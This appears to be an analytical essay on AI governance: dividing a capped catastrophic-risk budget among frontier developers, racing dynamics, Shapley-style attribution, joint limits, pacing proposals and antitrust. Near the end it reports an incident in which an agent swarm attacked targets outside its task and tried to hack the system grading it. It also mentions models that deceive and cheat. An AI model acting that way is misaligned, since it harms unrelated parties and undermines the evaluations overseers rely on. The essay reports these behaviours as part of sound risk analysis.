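Even a company that measures its rivals' risk perfectly has to decide which increases are small enough to ignore. Suppose the five developers in the running example start at 0.2% each, for a total of 1%, and each treats an increase of up to 5% in the industry's current total as negligible. The first developer relaxes its safeguards and adds 0.05 percentage points. The next adds 5% of the new total, and so on. Each developer does this once every six months.

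| Time | Relaxations so far | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.00% |
| 6 months | 5 | 1.28% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1.63% |
| 18 months | 15 | 2.08% |
| 24 months | 20 | 2.65% |

After two years, the total is more than two and a half times the limit, although no developer raised it by more than 5% at a time. The steps also get bigger, because developers measure each one against a total that earlier steps have already raised. The last step adds 0.13 percentage points. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a sudden version, in which one company drops its safeguards and several others respond at once, each counting only its own contribution.

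Each step also looks small compared with the industry's total, but adding 0.05 points to a developer's risk of 0.2% raises that developer's risk by a quarter. An authority that enforced fixed shares of 0.2% would forbid even the first step, but it might miss the increase if assessors could only say that a developer's risk was between 0.1% and 0.4%. Measuring every step against the original 1% would slow the rise without stopping it, since 20 steps of 0.05 points would still bring the total to 2%. To prevent the rise, all five developers would have to share a single allowance.

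OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would help only partly. If every company made and kept the same promise, the least protective one could never relax, because it would have no less protective rival. That would prevent a race to the bottom, but the others could still relax almost to its level. Suppose four developers have a risk of 0.1% each and the fifth has 0.6%, for a total of 1%. If the four relax to 0.5%, they are still more protective than the fifth, but the total rises to 2.6%. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, ought to rule this out, unless the company reaches 0.5% through steps that each seem too small to count.

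### What changed at Anthropic

Anthropic's framework has changed the most since the brief. The first version, released in 2023, mentioned rivals only in the case of an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this into the clause in the table. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, no longer implied that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't keep the risk from its models acceptably low.

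Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier pledge was already conditional, because the escape clause would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't meet similar standards. They also say that the change affects future safeguards and didn't weaken any already in place. Anthropic used to set a high standard that it could lower if rivals were lax, whereas it now sets a lower standard and promises more only if rivals are careful too or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models has moved from Anthropic's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

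The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
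- If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their level of protection.

Neither promise commits Anthropic to delay in a close race with one careless competitor, even if its other rivals are careful. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover. It also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar cost, but it doesn't necessarily promise to delay in the meantime. Some protections, including the existing ones against chemical and biological weapons, don't depend on what rivals do.

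These conditions may already matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a regulatory filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold.

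Version 3.4 also limits how Anthropic can use comparisons with rivals. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and partly justifies going ahead by saying that others pose similar risks, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. An authority could use that assessment to check a risk share.

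Reactions to the rewrite differ. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, especially of the loss of the pause commitment, but came to think that an honest account of the constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't have kept. They add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, and that invoking the escape clause would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They still worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

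### What can be attributed to rivals

The frameworks show only that companies wanted permission to relax their safeguards. Williams and colleagues describe no case in which a company had used one of these clauses. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that clause in September 2025 but kept the one about security.

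Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy is the best-documented case of a company weakening a commitment and citing competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company, in a statement, blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

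However, a company's explanation for its decision is weak evidence of the cause, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that a promise was too hard to keep. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also said that even the existing protections had taken great effort and that the highest security standards weren't currently possible. Anthropic might therefore have had to change its promises even without competition. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, hasn't happened yet, so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do. To get better evidence, an authority could require each developer to record, whenever it weakens a safeguard or a commitment, what it knew about its rivals at the time and what it would have done without them.

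Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A simple model of racing wouldn't predict this. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI.

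A pause in general release doesn't necessarily stop a company from training new models or using them internally, where some of the danger lies. In early December the pause was only days old, so there was no evidence yet on whether it would last through a rival's next big release.

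## Working out how much of a joint risk belongs to each developer

When racing makes two developers more dangerous, an authority that has given each a share of the allowed risk still has to decide whose share the extra risk counts against. A natural test is to measure each developer's *removal effect*, which is the total risk with everyone present minus the total risk without that developer. This also counts indirect harm, such as the danger a company creates by frightening its rivals into cutting their testing. But the removal effects can add up to more or less than the total risk.

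### What vanishes without a developer

As an invented example, suppose that developers A and B would each pose a risk of 0.1% a year if operating alone, because each would have time to test. When both are present, they race, and the total risk is 0.5% a year. Removing either developer would reduce the risk to 0.1%, a drop of 0.4 percentage points. Attributing that drop to each developer gives a sum of 0.8 percentage points, which exceeds the total risk of 0.5%.

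The sum is too high because it counts 0.3 percentage points of risk twice. That risk exists only when both developers are present, so removing either one eliminates all of it. Adding the risks each developer would pose alone gives 0.1% + 0.1% = 0.2%, which is too low because it omits the risk from racing.

More generally, let a and b be the risks that two developers would pose alone, and t the risk they pose together. Their removal effects are t − b and t − a. The sum of these differs from the true total by

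(2t − a − b) − t = t − a − b.

The removal effects add up to more than the total when the developers make each other more dangerous (t > a + b), and to less than the total when they mostly duplicate a danger that either would create anyway (t < a + b).

In the online forum post *marginal risk is bs*, the AI researcher David Krueger attacked judging a developer by how much it adds to the danger from others. He reasoned that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk would, on a naive estimate, be a third to a tenth of the total, and that a reduction of this size would hardly make an unacceptable risk of extinction acceptable.

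A commenter replied with a case in which the fraction is far smaller. Each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone. The first such system determines what happens to the world, and it has a 90% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If the first system is aligned, it holds back any misaligned ones that come later.

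| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% |

Removing one of the three developers lowers the total risk by only 2.88 points, because the other two would very probably build the system anyway. The three reductions sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the actual total risk. An authority that added up these reductions would conclude that the industry was within a total risk limit of 10%.

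Krueger accepted the correction and added a footnote to the post. If two AI systems go rogue and either alone would have killed everyone, the second makes no difference. Krueger also pointed out that the simple division works better when risks are small. In the running example, if the five developers' failures are independent, removing one developer lowers the total risk by about 0.198 percentage points. The five reductions add up to 0.992 percentage points, close to the total risk of 0.996%.

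Small risks don't help if the failures coincide, which was the footnote's other concern. If all five developers always fail in the same years, the total risk is 0.2%, and removing any one developer doesn't reduce it. Each could then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero if it measured against a baseline that included its rivals' models. Developers don't consistently specify whether they use such a baseline, according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

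Duplication and racing can also occur together. The commenter conceded that the three-developer calculation ignores both the chance of coordination and the greater temptation to defect when there are more parties. Suppose that removing the third developer led the other two to take more care, and the chance of misalignment fell from 90% to 80%. The risk would then be 76.8%, so the removal would have lowered it by 12.48 percentage points instead of 2.88.

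The two errors can cancel out. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes a group of two people and two causes of a disease. One person falls ill if exposed to either cause, and the other only if exposed to both. Either cause alone makes one person ill and both together make two people ill, so the effects add up. The numbers would be the same if each cause affected a different person and the causes didn't interact. So even if an authority found that removal effects summed to the total, it couldn't conclude that the developers don't affect each other's risk.

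### Charging developers in order

An easy way to make the developers' shares sum to the total risk is to add developers one at a time and assign each the resulting increase. In the racing case, the first developer added gets 0.1 points and the second gets 0.4. These sum to 0.5 because the second increase is measured from the level the first one reached.

A and B are identical, but one is assigned four times as much of the risk as the other. Assigning risk in historical order would favour whoever entered the industry first. With three developers, the same order would instead favour the last to enter, and by a much larger margin. The first developer is assigned 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88.

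Averaging over all possible orders removes the arbitrariness. A and B are each charged 0.25 points, and each of the three developers 29.76. This average is the *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021), which applies it to financial risk, explains that it is the only rule that meets a few fairness conditions. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to divide the risk of an extreme event among the actions of many interacting agents, and relies on four such conditions:

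- The shares sum to the total.
- Two contributors that always make the same difference get the same share.
- A contributor that never makes any difference gets nothing.
- If the risk is a sum of separate risks, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares of those risks.

For two developers, the rule assigns each one the risk it would pose alone plus half of whatever the combination adds or subtracts. For five, it averages the risk each developer adds over the 120 orders in which they could join the group. The arithmetic is easy, but it requires the total risk for each of the 31 possible groups of developers, and an authority can observe only the group that exists.

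Order matters in the same way when analysts divide a risk among causes instead of companies. In Gan's model, the risk rises from 6% under a common rule to 75% in a race because developers compete for the prize and because each ignores two-thirds of the hazard its own speed adds.

| Removed first | Risk after first removal | Share of the gap due to the contest |
|---|---|---|
| The contest | 12% | 91% |
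| The neglect of others' hazard | 33% | 39% |
| Average of both orders | | 65% |

Removing either force alone removes most of the danger, because each strengthens the other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. Commercial competition's share of the danger can therefore be correctly calculated as either 91% or 39%, and people can quote whichever figure supports their view.

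### Causes of cancer that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists faced this problem decades ago. They define the *attributable fraction* of a cause as the proportion of cases that wouldn't have happened without it, which is the removal effect divided by the total. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people per year: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both.

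Among people who both smoke and drink, giving up smoking would cut the rate from 12 to 3, so 75% of cases are attributable to smoking. Giving up alcohol would cut it from 12 to 4, so 67% are attributable to drinking. The fractions sum to 142% because cases that required both causes are counted under each. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum "has no upper limit" as more causes are included. Averaging each cause's contribution over the two orders in which the causes could be removed would give smoking 50% and drinking 42%, with 8% left for the background rate.

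An AI authority could easily repeat a mistake made in a debate about the causes of cancer. In the 1970s, US government scientists proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics replied that much less than 40% was left after subtracting the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other factors. That reply wrongly assumes that every case has a single cause. Similarly, a developer couldn't prove that it was responsible for at most 5% of the risk by showing that its rivals were responsible for 95%.

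Calculating removal effects is difficult even with plenty of data. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, studied ten risk factors for stroke with data from 32 countries. They point out that improving people's diets prevents some strokes directly and also lowers blood pressure, which changes how many strokes a later blood pressure treatment can prevent. Analysts usually allow for the strokes already prevented but not for the change in blood pressure. An assessor would make the same error by subtracting A's own risk from the total and leaving B's unchanged if B would have tested more carefully without A.

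Ferguson and colleagues also stress that "removing" a risk factor strictly means comparing the real world with one in which the factor never existed. Closing an AI company, by contrast, wouldn't recall its published research, its open-weight models or the rival models trained on its outputs. A developer's removal effect could therefore be much larger than the reduction in risk an authority would get by revoking its licence now.

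### Sorting catastrophes by which comes first

Statisticians who study *competing risks*, where several causes of death threaten the same person, sort deaths by cause and calculate a separate hazard rate for each. As Rodríguez (2001) explains in the lecture notes *Competing Risks*, these rates must sum to the overall hazard rate because every death goes into exactly one category. If two causes can occur at the same moment, statisticians treat the combination as a separate category.

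An authority could sort AI catastrophes the same way, by the developer whose system causes the first one, with an extra category for attacks that use several developers' models. In the racing case, if A and B are equally likely to be first, each gets 0.25 points, the same as under the Shapley value. But if A releases early and B responds by cutting its testing, all the extra danger arises at B. Sorting by first cause then gives A 0.1 points and B 0.4, even though B would pose a risk of only 0.1% without A. The Shapley value still gives each developer 0.25.

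The sorted rates also don't show how much removing a developer would reduce the risk. Suppose there are 100 equally likely versions of the next decade. The first catastrophe comes from A in ten and from B in another ten, and the remaining 80 have none. After a first catastrophe, governments shut the industry down, so nobody learns what would have happened next, and at least three different possibilities fit these figures.

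| If A had never existed | Risk without A | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| B would have caused a catastrophe later in each of A's ten bad decades | 20% | 0 points |
| B would have caused its own ten and no others | 10% | 10 points |
| B would have had no rival to race, and would have caused only two | 2% | 18 points |

More data wouldn't settle which story is true, as Tsiatis (1975) proved for the first two kinds of story in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. Even if analysts knew exactly how often each cause occurs first, and at what age, infinitely many relationships between the causes would fit that information equally well. A model in which the causes are independent always fits perfectly, so its good fit is no evidence that they are independent.

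Tsiatis gives an example with two causes of death in laboratory animals. With one set of values in the paper, an animal exposed only to the first cause has a 37% chance of living to age 10. An analyst with perfect records of animals exposed to both causes, who assumed the causes were independent, would calculate that chance as 14%. The third story in the table is even harder, because Tsiatis's model assumes that removing one cause doesn't change when the others would kill.

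*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) offers a partial solution by establishing conditions under which data on explanatory variables can reveal what the records alone can't. One such approach needs a variable that affects only one cause. Rodríguez is sceptical of it because nobody can check that the variable has no effect on the other causes.

There are no AI catastrophes to sort, so an authority would learn more from watching how rivals respond when a developer holds back. It could do this during the pause in general releases that Anthropic announced in November 2026. If other companies now test for longer, that would suggest that Anthropic's removal effect includes some of their risk. The evidence would be limited because Anthropic remains a competitor.

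### Dividing the bill

A rule for attributing risk is most useful when somebody has to pay for victims' compensation, insurance premiums or inspections. The payments should add up to the full bill. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) applies the Shapley value to harm that spreads through a network. The method divides the bill equally among all paths from the original source to the victim, then divides each path's share equally among everyone on that path except the victim. Suppose A's stolen model harms a victim by two paths, one direct and one through a product that B built on the model. A pays for all of the first path and half of the second, so A owes three-quarters of the bill and B owes one-quarter.

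But dividing the bill fairly doesn't necessarily create good incentives. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. In the racing case, a second developer adds 0.4 points of risk, an expected loss of $4 billion a year. Under the Shapley value it pays for only 0.25 points, or $2.5 billion. A company that expected to earn $3 billion a year would therefore join, although it would do more harm than good. Charging each developer its full removal effect would deter that company, but would collect $8 billion a year for an expected loss of $5 billion. An authority that wants to discourage racing might accept this surplus, but an insurer trying only to cover its costs would not.

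Payment after the event also has limits, because a catastrophe could bankrupt every company responsible or leave nobody to collect from. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that after-the-fact liability is inadequate for frontier AI and in some respects perverse, and that regulation in advance is urgently needed, partly because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

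An attribution rule divides a total risk that the authority must supply, so it cannot establish whether that total is safe. It can divide a total of 50% as precisely as one of 0.5%. Attributed shares can even fall as the total risk rises. In the commenter's case, the share per developer is 72 percentage points with one developer, 43.2 with two, and 29.76 with three, while the total rises from 72% to more than 89%. If an authority capped each developer's attributed risk at 30%, it would approve all three developers operating together but forbid one from operating alone.

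## Setting limits when the shares do not add up

An authority that wants to keep the total risk below 1% a year can't rely on five stand-alone estimates of 0.2% each. The estimates may share a false assumption, the developers may make each other more dangerous, and some harms may require models from several developers. The authority could respond by setting smaller shares, holding back part of the limit, reassessing all developers after each major release, restricting them all at once, or controlling the pace of development. None of these measures deals with every problem, so the authority would probably have to combine them.

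### Smaller shares with a safety margin

The easiest change is to make the shares add up to less than the limit. If each developer gets 0.1% instead of 0.2%, every true risk could be twice its estimate and the total would still be within 1%. This protects against ordinary assessment errors and against rivals making each other slightly more dangerous. The authority needs only the stand-alone estimates and the power to refuse a licence.

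A smaller share also leaves less room for doubt about the tests' reliability, so a company has more reason to look for an assessor who won't admit any.

A margin doesn't help much when the assessors have left out a risk altogether. In the earlier example, the developers' shared safety method has a 10% chance of failing, and a failure would raise each developer's risk to 5%. Halving the shares from 0.2% to 0.1% lowers the total risk only from 3.2% to 2.7%.

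### Dividing a 1% limit into shares and reserves

The authority could instead set the margin aside for particular dangers. Suppose it reserves 0.4 percentage points of the 1% for common causes and 0.1 points for harms that combine several developers' models. That leaves each of the five developers 0.1%, the same share as before, but someone now has to estimate the common and combined risks and check that they fit within the amounts reserved for them.

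That person or team would need access to all five companies' training methods, suppliers and safety tests, and permission to test their models together. They would also need the power to make every company fix a weakness that none of them caused alone.

The assessors have to agree on which risks count toward a developer's share and which count toward the common-cause reserve. Each developer's 0.1% should cover its risk *if the shared assumptions hold*, and the reserve should cover the risk if they don't. Without such a rule, an assessor might count a shared flaw twice, which wastes part of the limit, or leave it for someone else to count, which is dangerous. Developers would also have a reason to describe their own weaknesses as industry-wide, because that would move the risk out of their shares.

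Under this scheme, the possibility that the method doesn't work adds 2.3 percentage points to the total risk (a 10% chance of a 22.6% risk), more than five times the reserve.

For the sudden release, suppose that everything fits at first. One developer then releases a model early, which raises its own risk from 0.1% to 0.2%. Two of its rivals cut their testing to keep up, and their risks rise to 0.25% each. An attacker can also combine the new model with an older one that has weak safeguards, so the risk of combined harms doubles. (These numbers are invented.)

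| Part of the limit | Allowed | False shared assumption | Sudden release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers' shares | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.9% |
| Common causes | 0.4% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Combined harms | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Total | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

The false assumption pushes the common-cause risk over its reserve but leaves the developers within their shares. All five assessors still report a risk of 0.1%, so the authority would notice the problem only if it had estimated the common risk separately. The sudden release pushes three developers over their shares, although two of them had released nothing. It also pushes the risk from combined harms over its reserve.

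The authority can repair the common-cause reserve by also limiting each developer's risk if the method doesn't work. If that risk is at most 0.8% for each developer, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that case is about 4%. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that the method doesn't work gives 0.4%, which fits within the reserve and brings the total to about 0.94%. A developer could meet the limit with monitoring that doesn't depend on the method. The total still depends on the 10% estimate, and would be about 1.3% if the true chance were 20%. The added limit also covers only the assumptions that someone has thought to list.

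### Reassessing developers after a major release

To deal with interaction, the authority could reassess the developers whenever one of them makes a major release. It would have to reassess all five, because most of the added risk may arise at the other four.

Developers would have to notify the authority before each release. They would also have to report powerful models they use only internally, because rivals may also speed up when they hear about those. The authority should collect this information itself rather than have companies exchange it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that competitors who share projected release dates or pricing plans could end up coordinating commercially, even without a formal agreement.

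Reassessment may be too slow. If each of the five developers makes a major release every three months, there are 20 releases a year, or about one every two and a half weeks. Reassessing all five for each release means 100 assessments a year. If a round takes a month, the next release arrives before the assessors have finished. Assessors also need to predict how rivals will respond because, as the AI Futures Project points out, assessing a risk afterwards is useless when a single failure is irreversible.

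Alternatively, assessors could estimate each developer's risk assuming the worst behaviour they think plausible from its rivals. If all five developers are within their shares even then, the shares still add up after a surprise release. A developer could make its share easier to meet by accepting a licence condition to finish its tests whatever its rivals do, because its risk would then depend less on them. Developers would find it harder to stay within their shares under this method, and assessors might underestimate how badly a rival could behave.

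### One joint limit that restricts everyone

A joint limit applies to the total risk. When the estimated total reaches 1%, the authority stops all five developers from releasing or training more capable models until the estimate falls. In principle this deals with common causes, interaction and combined harms, because they all count towards the total. But the authority needs up-to-date estimates of all three, and the power to restrict companies that have done nothing wrong.

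Felstead describes a similar scheme by Alaga and Schuett, which uses tests for dangerous abilities rather than a probability:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too.
4. Researchers study the ability and put safety precautions in place.
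5. Work resumes once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

A joint limit gives each developer an incentive to use up the allowance before its rivals do. Suppose a risky release would earn a company $3 billion but trigger a freeze that costs each of the five $2 billion. The company would still gain $1 billion, while the other four would lose $8 billion in total. For much the same reason, fishing fleets under a shared catch limit have raced to land fish before the season closed. The authority could reduce the incentive by keeping individual shares under the joint limit, or by charging whoever triggers a freeze for its full cost.

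A freeze also doesn't remove the risk from models already in use, so the authority may have to order companies to withdraw some of them. If the estimate of total risk leaves out a shared flaw, the limit won't trigger when it should.

### A common rule on pace

A rule on pace that applies to all developers targets racing directly. In Gan's model, such a rule lowers the risk from 75% to 6%, whereas restraint by one of three developers lowers it only to 57%. The rule can also be easier to check than a limit stated as a probability, because inspectors can measure computing power.

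The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, requiring each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive internal access would check the figures. They wouldn't have to decide whether each project was about safety, because companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety allocation. If a company used this allocation to make its models more capable, its rivals could copy the research.

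Companies could still evade the rule. A customer could use a model to produce training data and sell that data to the developer, so the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. During a full pause, companies could stockpile data for later, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

The AI Futures Project also identifies a bigger weakness, that a fixed percentage provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. The group therefore prefers a well-run risk limit, even though a rule on computing power would be harder for a government to use against one company.

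A rule on pace doesn't limit the total risk either. It would help with the false assumption in the worked example only if researchers used the extra time to find and fix the flaw. If a year's delay gave them an even chance of doing so, the chance that the method doesn't work would fall from 10% to 5%, and the total risk from 2.8% to 1.7%. That is a large improvement, but the total risk would still exceed the limit.

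### Requiring different safety methods

The authority could also try to reduce what the developers have in common. If they used different safety methods, a single hidden flaw couldn't affect all of them.

Suppose, as before, that the best available method has a 10% chance of not working, and that each developer's risk is 0.2% if its method works and 5% if it doesn't. The table compares an industry where every developer uses that method with two where developers use more varied methods, whose flaws are independent.

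| Methods in use | At least one catastrophe | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| All five use the best method | 3.2% | 0.23% |
| Each uses a different, equally reliable method | 3.4% | 0.05% |
| One uses the best method, four use others that are twice as likely not to work | 5.2% | 0.11% |

If four developers switch to equally reliable alternatives, the chance of joint failure falls by about four-fifths and the chance of at least one catastrophe barely changes. But the chance that at least one developer is using a method that doesn't work rises from 10% to 41%. If the alternatives are less reliable, which seems likely because the four would have to give up the best method, the total risk rises to 5.2%.

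An authority that limits the chance of *at least one* catastrophe therefore has little reason to make companies use different methods. It has more reason to do so if two catastrophes in the same year would be far worse than one, or if it needs the other companies' systems to help contain the first catastrophe. Different methods might also help researchers learn which ones work. But when everyone uses the same method, more people look for its flaws, and a single repair helps all five companies.

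The authority would do better to require different safeguards *within* each company. In the earlier calculation, independent monitoring at every company cut the total from 3.2% to 1.4%, and it would also make joint failures rarer. But each company would have to pay for more safeguards, and assessors would have to check that the safeguards don't share a weakness.

### Licensing fewer developers

Developers might race less if there were fewer of them. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two racing developers and 75% with three, although in other models each competitor is more careful when there are more than two. Having fewer developers also makes every other option easier, because there are fewer AI models to test together and fewer developers to reassess after a release.

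But with fewer developers, more depends on each assessment. With two developers, the authority can give each a share of 0.5%. If one assessment is ten times too low, the actual total is 5.5%. With five developers and shares of 0.2%, the same error brings the total to 2.8%. This isn't a decisive objection, because fewer assessments also mean fewer chances for error. If each assessment has the same chance of being ten times too low, the expected total is the same in both cases.

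But the authority may find it harder to enforce the limit. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all depend on two companies, a government will hesitate to suspend either. The companies would also have more political influence and fewer rivals able to expose their mistakes.

The market may become concentrated anyway. Felstead cites a RAND study that finds some characteristics of a natural monopoly in the market for the large models on which other AI products are built. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, has urged US antitrust agencies to stop a handful of companies from taking control of AI development. A safety authority that limited the number of licences would work against that aim.

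### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

American policy so far relies mainly on companies to oversee themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page, deliberately light-touch document that President Trump called "morally binding". It is voluntary but refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

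The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing that combine companies' own controls and internal monitoring with independent audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

These layers could improve each company's stand-alone risk estimate, because outside auditors may catch errors that the company would miss or hide. But the accord appears to set no limit on the speed of development or the total risk from all six companies. Basu mentions neither limit, and sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. If each company arranges its own audits, nobody is responsible for looking for flaws that the companies share or for testing their models in combination.

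Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only a start.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei (2026) had called for a slowdown about two weeks earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposes building AI at a rate that gives companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. He doesn't want companies to stop training models altogether.

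He gives two main reasons. One is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other reason is the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. If he's right, assessors should count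 at least part of this risk as a common cause.

Amodei thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

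1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get continuing access to each company, similar to that of employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

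Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei wrote in November that the company had started working with the evaluators. He also proposed legislation that would add risk assessments, audits and a limit on the speed of self-improvement.

The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project suggests about nine months for a similar rule, so supporters of pacing disagree widely about how much delay is enough.

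Pacing also depends on researchers being able to solve the problem with more time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism without arguing for it. If the extra time didn't lead to better safety methods, a slowdown would mostly postpone the danger.

### The antitrust objection

Companies that agree to slow down may break the law. American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to restrict output without weighing its benefits. For most other agreements, they ask whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. Felstead applies these rules to four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

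| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output |
| Each company agrees with the same auditor to pause when any model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
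| A law requires the pause | None, because companies are obeying the law |

An authority with legal powers could therefore impose shares, a joint limit or a speed limit without creating this problem, which mainly affects companies that try to do the same privately. A "morally binding" accord probably wouldn't protect these companies, because it isn't a legal requirement.

Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. In the suit, filed on 18 September 2026, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and did so mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and the other companies' leaders publicly supported it. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company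 slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition.

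Federal officials were also suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. According to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

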